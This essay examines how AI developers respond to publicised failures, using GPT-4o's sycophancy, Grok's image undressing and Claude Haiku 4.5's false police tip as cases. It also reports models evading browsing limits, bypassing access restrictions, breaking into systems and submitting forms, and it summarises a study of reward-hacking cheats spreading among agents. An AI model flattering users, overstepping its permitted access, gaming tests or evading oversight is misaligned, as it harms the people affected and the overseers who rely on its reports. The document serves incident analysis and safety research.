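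Some developers let people download a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The developer can publish a better version later but cannot recall the copies. Marketing AI Institute quotes a commentator, Roetzer, on the GPT-4o update: "If this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back." As with the Brotli decoder, each owner has to replace their own copy. But an owner who prefers the old behaviour won't want to, and people who want to misuse a model may learn from the publicity which version to keep.

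Developers can also choose between quick and slow remedies. Quick remedies include editing the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation), going back to an earlier version of the model, and adding a classifier, a separate program that checks requests or actions and blocks the bad ones. Retraining changes the model itself, but it takes longer and may change other behaviour too.

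A quick fix can stop the harm people complained about without removing its cause. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors the company's models in real time. If a model tries to escape its testing environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This protection is useful, but the model may well try the same thing again.

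Repairs are also harder to verify in AI models than in ordinary software. An administrator can test a server for Heartbleed with a single request, but a model can answer the same question differently each time, so a test can miss a rare failure by chance. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 200 tries. The developer changes something and then gets 50 harmless answers in a row. If the change did nothing, the chance of this result is 0.995 to the power of 50, or about 78%. The developer would need about 600 harmless answers in a row to bring that chance below 5%, and even then would have tested only one wording of one question. The "repair date" of an AI failure is therefore often just the day the developer announced a change.

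### The flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The cause was in how OpenAI trains its models, which partly involves scoring their answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new score and other changes together weakened the effect of the main score, which had limited flattery.

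Users noticed the sycophancy soon after the release, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days and decided by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt late that night and began rolling back to the previous version on Monday. So the fix came after users' complaints but before some of the press coverage. On 30 April, Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, called the bug "a big story" and had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it.

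It is hard to say how much the publicity mattered, because the complaints that embarrassed OpenAI were also its best evidence of the problem. Before the launch, some of its expert testers had privately warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, because its automated tests looked good and a small group of trial users seemed to like the new version. It acted on the public complaints and not on the private warning, but the warning was vague. The testers were more worried about tone and style, and none of them explicitly reported sycophancy. By Sunday, OpenAI had two days of reactions from ordinary users to go on.

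The effect on OpenAI's longer-term priorities is clearer, since the company knew about the risk of sycophancy but gave it a higher priority only after a public failure. Its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but the release process did not include a test for sycophancy. After the rollback, OpenAI started adding one and promised to block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even ones it could not measure exactly.

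### Grok's image editing

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In late 2025 it had a new feature that let users alter pictures. Between 28 and 31 December, X users began regularly asking it to undress women and girls in photographs, according to a timeline by Futurism. Musk first commented on 2 January 2026, with a laughing emoji. The same day, French prosecutors promised an investigation, and India's IT ministry reportedly gave X 72 hours to describe its countermeasures.

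Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that complaints were pouring in by 3 January, and that a post from Grok's account promised an urgent fix for "lapses in safeguards". The next day X's safety team said that it removed illegal images and suspended the accounts behind them, measures that did not change the feature itself. Zeale (2026) reported that, as of 7 January, xAI had not announced a suspension of image editing or a timetable for changing it.

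On 14 January, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying subscribers. By then, California's attorney general had opened an investigation, and several other countries had blocked Grok or started inquiries, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026). A day after the announcement, The Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports that the restriction was not yet working.

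In this case the publicity clearly came before the restrictions, but it was not enough by itself to bring them quickly. The story was international news by 3 January, and the restrictions followed 11 days later, after governments had threatened consequences. Technical difficulty probably explains little of the delay, because xAI hosted the feature and could have switched it off while working on a more precise fix. Since the governments were reacting to the same images and coverage, the dates don't show how much of the effect came from bad press and how much from legal pressure.

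### The false homicide tip

In July 2026 Anthropic ran an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its models, had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia, with a police tip form. The model wrote that it might have information and recalled someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a culprit. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form. Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

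The website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), though Anthropic gives the date as 8 October. Anthropic published its own report on 9 October.

At least part of the fix came before the publicity. By the time the report appeared, Anthropic had built tools that blocked the behaviour in tests on the report's cases. It had also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such actions. But the company was still changing the model's training, and Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic did not consider such training sufficient by itself, at least in the short term.

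These measures applied to more than the police tip. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of their web-browsing tool. The police tip made the headlines, but cutting off internet access stopped all four kinds of behaviour in the affected tests.

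Noticing the failure took the most time. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic also told the State Department that one of its models had submitted a visa application through the department's public website in May and 19 more in August. The department processed none of them. If anyone at Anthropic had noticed the May application, the company might have blocked form submissions before the model reached the Philadelphia page. Publicity could not have helped Anthropic notice sooner, because nobody outside the company knew either.

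But publicity for earlier incidents may have helped. On 30 July Anthropic had disclosed three cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. It later paused some training, and staff it had moved to security work had to meet set criteria before returning to their old jobs, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

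The company also kept searching its records. It had found the first three cases by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts, but the scan missed some. In August it found a fourth case, from January, while assembling transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). This search may have contributed to the discovery of the false tip a few weeks later.

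### Comparing the dates

| | GPT-4o | Grok | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure began | 24–25 April 2025 | 28–31 December 2025 | 18 July 2026 |
| Outsiders complained or knew | Within days | By 2 January 2026 | 7 October |
| Developer recognised the problem | 27 April | By 3 January | 28 September |
| First change to the system | 27 April | 14 January (announced) | By 9 October |
| From recognition to first change | Under a day | 11 days or more | 11 days or less |

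Publicity did not determine how quickly the three companies fixed their failures. Grok's failure was an international scandal, while almost nobody outside Anthropic knew about the false tip until the company had a fix ready. Yet once xAI had acknowledged the problem, it took at least as long as Anthropic to act. OpenAI was the fastest of the three, probably in part because it had an older version to return to.

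The comparison is imperfect because some remedies are harder than others and some companies restrict their products more readily. Anthropic also knew it was about to publish, so the publicity it expected may have acted as a deadline, as the announcement dates for POODLE and Logjam may have for OpenSSL.

A few famous cases can't establish the order in which developers generally fix failures. All three of these became news, so they don't show how long developers take to fix failures that get no coverage. Those failures are hard to find and therefore hard to include in a comparison. In May 2026, Google's Gemini model guessed its way into the websites of three real companies during a security test. Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it in September, according to Bot Mutiny. If the newspaper had not asked, the incident might still be secret.

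The most useful comparison would be with failures that outsiders reported privately to a developer, but none of the cases here began that way. OpenAI's testers come closest, and their warning did not delay the launch. Anthropic's January incident was also private, but it went unnoticed for about seven months, so it is evidence about detection rather than about how a company handles reports.

### Blocking the prompt that went viral

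Publicity can influence what a developer fixes as well as when. A failure often becomes famous through a particular prompt (the text a user types), which thousands of people can then try. The developer can quickly block that prompt and show that the famous example no longer works, even if a slightly different prompt still causes the same failure.

X's remedy was narrow, covering the Grok account on X and the kind of picture that had caused the scandal. X called its changes "technological measures", which could mean a filter in front of the model or a change to the model itself. OpenAI's rollback was much broader. It replaced the whole model, so the company did not need to know which flattering conversations were circulating online.

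To find out whether a repair covers more than the viral prompt, a researcher can test that prompt and several paraphrases before and after the repair. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each version initially produces the harmful response in 80% of tries. If the viral wording then works in 2% of tries and the paraphrases in 70%, the developer has mostly blocked the wording. If every version falls to around 10%, the repair is probably more general. The researcher should also test a similar failure that nobody has publicised, since a developer that cares mainly about headlines would have little reason to fix it.

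A hosted model's old version may become unavailable as soon as the developer replaces it, so researchers who want to compare the two versions have to test the old one before the change, when they may not know that one is coming. If the weights are downloadable, they can keep both versions and compare them at any time.

A narrow change can still be a sensible first step. OpenAI's edit to the system prompt on Sunday night reduced the flattery while engineers prepared the full rollback. A quick change does harm only if the developer makes no further fixes once the press coverage ends.

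### Where to report a failure

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software can usually report it privately and get a CVE number. Longpre and colleagues (2025) argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that the arrangements for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI systems are far less developed. They recommended standard report forms and rules of conduct for the researchers who test these systems. They also wanted developers to run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect good-faith researchers from legal action.

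Their third proposal was shared infrastructure to pass each report to every company it might concern. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, often works on several developers' models. If the finder tells only one developer, the others stay exposed.

Publicity may matter more when reporting channels are poor. A user who gets no answer from a developer can post a screenshot on social media, where a journalist or an executive may see it. That might get the problem fixed sooner, but it also shows other people how to cause it. This route favours failures that fit in a screenshot over those that show up only across many conversations.

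The US government has since required AI companies to report incidents, though the requirement was not meant to help outsiders who find flaws. On 9 October 2026, the day of Anthropic's report, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, declared that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy the harm. The group called this process "not optional", but did not explain in its statement how the government would enforce the duty or what penalties would follow, as Curi and colleagues point out. It also set no standard form or severity scale.

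The duty could reduce the role of the press, because an affected organisation should now hear about an incident whether or not a reporter asks. But it covers only what companies notice, and the Philadelphia tip went unnoticed for 72 days. Companies also still decide themselves how serious an incident is. Anthropic considered its October cases "significantly less severe" than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier, while the Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed Anthropic's voluntary disclosure but told TechCrunch that it showed the need for credible outside verification.

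Better records would also let researchers test whether companies fix publicised failures first. For each failure, a company would have to log when it learned of the problem, how serious it judged the problem to be, when it changed the system and when the first news story appeared. Researchers could then compare how quickly publicised and unpublicised failures of similar seriousness were fixed. The company would have to record its judgement before any coverage, because a headline can make a failure look more serious.

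## Do vivid AI failures draw attention away from graver ones?

Even if developers fix publicised failures first, other failures lose out only if the publicity takes resources away from them. Crowding-out is the claim that attention, staff time or political effort spent on one failure reduces what another receives. This requires the supply of these resources to be fixed, or to grow by less than the publicised failure uses.

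A drop in the share of repair time spent on a serious failure is not enough to show that a scandal has crowded it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's safety staff have 100 hours a week for repairs and spend 20 of them on an obscure but serious failure. A scandal then takes up 50 hours. If the total stays at 100 and the company halves all other work, the serious failure gets 10 hours. But if managers respond by paying for 200 hours, 150 remain for other work, and the serious failure may get 30, which is more than before even though its share has fallen from 20% to 15%.

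The rival claim is that a vivid failure can attract resources for work on the whole class of failures it belongs to. Managers who would not fund work on an abstract danger may do so after seeing an example, and a tool built to catch one failure often catches others. OpenAI's new test for sycophancy and Anthropic's internet cutoff after the false tip in Philadelphia both fit this claim, although outsiders don't know what the staff would otherwise have worked on.

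### Existential risk and present harms

The debate over whether some AI dangers draw attention away from others has mostly concerned existential risk, the possibility that AI will one day destroy humanity, and present harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public assesses risks, disputes that demand.

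*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and questions each one. One version is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which distract from present harms. But the success of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk. Even if the talk attracted money, that money would not necessarily reduce work on present harms.

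Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the argument with three online experiments in 2024. The 10,800 participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group saw five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups saw five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

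Depending on the experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. In both February and June, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They had no consistent effect on ratings of present harms.

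In May, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This was the closest any result came to showing distraction, but it narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In June, with more participants, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance. Based on the reported figures, a true drop of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. In February, the existential headlines also slightly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms, which favours the rival claim.

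Hoes and Gilardi's findings are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people care much less about present harms. They are weaker evidence about the effect of reading such headlines for years, and weaker still about the effect on budgets. Survey participants can rate two dangers highly, but a laboratory has to divide its engineers' time between them. Some participants also ranked the risks or had the chance to sign a petition, which is closer to a real choice, but Hoes and Gilardi used the ratings to test the distraction claim.

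*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took the result as confirmation that people should generally assume such distraction claims are false. Hoes was more cautious in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that the result is evidence against individuals being distracted. It leaves open whether institutions shift their funding, expertise and regulatory attention, which is the part of the claim that matters most for repairs.

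It is also unclear whether present harms or existential risk is the more vivid danger. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* observed that superintelligent AI lends itself to wonderful stories, which make it easy to talk about but do not show that it is the greatest risk. But Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that job losses, damaged relationships and mental health problems raise concern more than extinction does. They work for advocacy and communications groups, so they were looking for messages that mobilise people. If they are right, present harms may be more likely to draw attention away from existential risk than the other way round.

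### Attention, worry and distrust

People's attention may be more limited than their capacity for worry. Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2026), in *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media?*, summarise research on the Covid-19 pandemic, when discussion of climate change fell on Twitter and in the news. One study they cite found much stronger evidence for a limit on attention than for a limit on worry. Hoes and Gilardi measured something closer to worry, so their result is about what one would expect from that earlier work and does not rule out competition for attention.

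Kalashi and colleagues studied this competition for attention on the social network Bluesky, using 645.5 million reposts from before and after the conflict between Iran, the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Reposts about Israel and the Palestinians tended to rise with reposts about the new conflict. By contrast, nearly half of the users whose conflict-related reposts had mostly been about Russia and Ukraine switched their main focus to the new conflict. Other political topics also made up a smaller share of reposts. Some users had returned to their earlier habits by the summer.

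If AI failures work the same way, a scandal about one AI agent might draw attention to other failures of agents and away from, say, biased hiring software. This is only an analogy, because wars differ from software failures, and reposts from staff time. The public can also come to pay attention to more issues at once. *Measuring the Volatility of the Political agenda in Public Opinion* (2018) found that the effective number of issues in British opinion polls, which accounts for how evenly attention is spread, grew from around 9 in 1993 to 11 or 12 in 2015.

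Experiments on distrust give the rival claim some support. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had about 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind with its work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and did its job. On a seven-point scale of how inclined chatbot assistants in general are to act immorally, participants who read about the chatbot's misdeed gave an average rating of 3.93, compared with 2.74 among those who read the harmless version. The human's misdeed hurt the reputation of human assistants about as much.

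In a second experiment, with 684 people, the researchers named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs and humans in general. Ezal's misdeed made people think worse of AIs in general when Ezal was an AI, but not of humans in general when Ezal was human. So one vivid failure can change how people see unrelated AI systems. But people who distrust AI don't necessarily support fixing a particular obscure failure. Their distrust could lead to broad safety rules, or they might stop using chatbots.

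### Databases made from news reports

To check whether the gravest failures get the most coverage, researchers need a list of failures that does not itself depend on coverage. The best-known lists do depend on it. Contributors to the AI Incident Database mostly submit news articles, which editors then review. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, its larger monitor relies on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, and the monitor probably covers only a subset of all incidents.

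*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six steps between a harm and a database entry. People must be able to detect the harm, recognise that AI was responsible, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report and count it as within its scope. Small disadvantages at each step compound. In a hypothetical example where a dramatic failure has an 80% chance of passing each step and a gradual one has a 50% chance, about 26% of the dramatic failures would enter the database, compared with fewer than 2% of the gradual ones.

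A shocking chatbot answer that goes viral in the United States is very likely to be recorded as an incident. Mengesha and colleagues contrast it with a credit-scoring system in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No single victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system before anyone identifies the problem. Some harms to children are also likely to be missed. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event to report.

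The counts also depend on what editors look for. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and judging by their titles, about 15 concerned Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that reports of manipulated election videos had prompted a search back through Kosovo's local news. The search saved incidents that foreign media had mostly ignored, but the count does not show that Kosovo has an unusual number of AI failures. The number of articles attached to an incident is also an unreliable measure of its fame. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) cites one prolific contributor who said they stopped looking for articles when the new ones became uninteresting or time ran out.

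Changes in news coverage over time can mislead too. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites research showing that news attention per fatal air accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while such accidents became rarer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance, suggests that individual AI failures may instead get less coverage as the systems become routine, so the databases would miss more of them.

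Severity scores do not remove the bias. MIT researchers offer a tracker in which a language model rates the severity of every incident in the AI Incident Database, using the news reports attached to each one. TIME reported that the approach had yet to be fully validated. A lurid article could lead the model to rate a failure as more serious, so coverage and severity scores might correlate partly because both come from the same articles. Even perfect ratings of the recorded incidents would not show whether the unrecorded ones were worse.

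Comparing news coverage with academic papers avoids some of this circularity. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that malicious use of AI was the second most common category of risk in news articles and the third most common in academic work. The difference is small, and researchers choose topics for many reasons besides danger, so it does not show that news outlets have the wrong priorities.

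### A false tip and a contagious cheat

The Philadelphia tip became international news. Reward hacking is a less vivid kind of failure, in which an AI gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, Harvard, 2026) studied it in 17 experiments. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. Vaid told the agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent could cheat by making its program return the wrong answer whenever it recognised the faulty test.

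The experiments involved 20,111 agents, about four fifths of them running the same OpenAI model. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of submitted code. When that record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did not stop them from influencing other agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record cheated. Vaid planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Warnings from honest agents kept that share to 12%.

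Other results make the problem look more manageable. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so the results do not show how often such an outbreak would start in a real company.

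This cheating is arguably graver than a false tip to the police, because companies increasingly use agents in teams, and a shortcut that one automated check accepts could spread through a lot of software. But the cheating in the experiments harmed nobody, whereas the tip reached a real police website. Which is graver depends on how often real teams of agents share such records and how much damage their cheating would do, neither of which the experiments measured.

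It is also too early to call Vaid's study neglected, because it came out in November 2026 and journalists have had little time to cover it. A fair comparison would count the stories about each failure in the same outlets over the same number of days after that failure became public.

Even a large gap in coverage would not show that one failure had crowded out work on the other, because the two need different repairs. Anthropic cut its tests off from the internet. Vaid recommends that systems mark work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, a change any company running teams of agents can make itself. To detect crowding out, researchers would need to know how staff spent their time. If work on unrelated failures fell at a company after a scandal, but not at similar companies without one, the scandal would be the likely cause.

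### Ranking AI risks

For ordinary software, researchers can compare the attention a flaw gets with records of attacks, as Akhoundali and colleagues did using popularity on GitHub. Similar records exist for a few AI harms. Mengesha and colleagues mention, for example, the crash reports that companies file for automated vehicles.

The numbers for most AI harms are far less certain, even when the harm is already happening. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They counted 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Most of the jump presumably comes from a few entries that each cover many conversations, including one based on OpenAI's statement about its users, rather than from a 5,000-fold rise in danger. The researchers recommend giving no estimate when experts cannot agree or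 when their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

People can rank rare or future harms only by judgement. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks, in three rounds that let them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. When asked which three risks worried them most, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. That shows some agreement, since random picks would have given each risk 12.5%. Still, nearly three quarters of the experts did not include it.

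The experts rated the top five risks almost equally severe, with averages between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale. For two of them, dangerous AI capabilities and AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, they put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5% and 21.0%, with margins of error of about five points. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in damage. Saeri and colleagues warn that these figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Waiting until 2030 will not show whether the estimates were accurate, since the outcome of one five-year period can hardly distinguish a 21% chance from a 5% chance.

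The experts' top concerns also differed from their severity ratings. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among their concerns but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may be more salient to people outside the relevant specialty, which would be a small example of vividness affecting experts. They also suggest that the severity scale may have missed something the experts cared about, in which case the concern was reasonable.

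A grave failure can be neglected even when no vivid one draws attention away from it. *Social learning drives underprioritization of collective challenges* (2026) presents a mathematical model of two equally severe problems, in which people's concern about one depends more on what others around them think. That problem gets lower priority because concern about it builds up in one group and barely reaches the other group. Future AI harms are probably similar to that problem, since nobody has experienced them and people can only learn about them from others.
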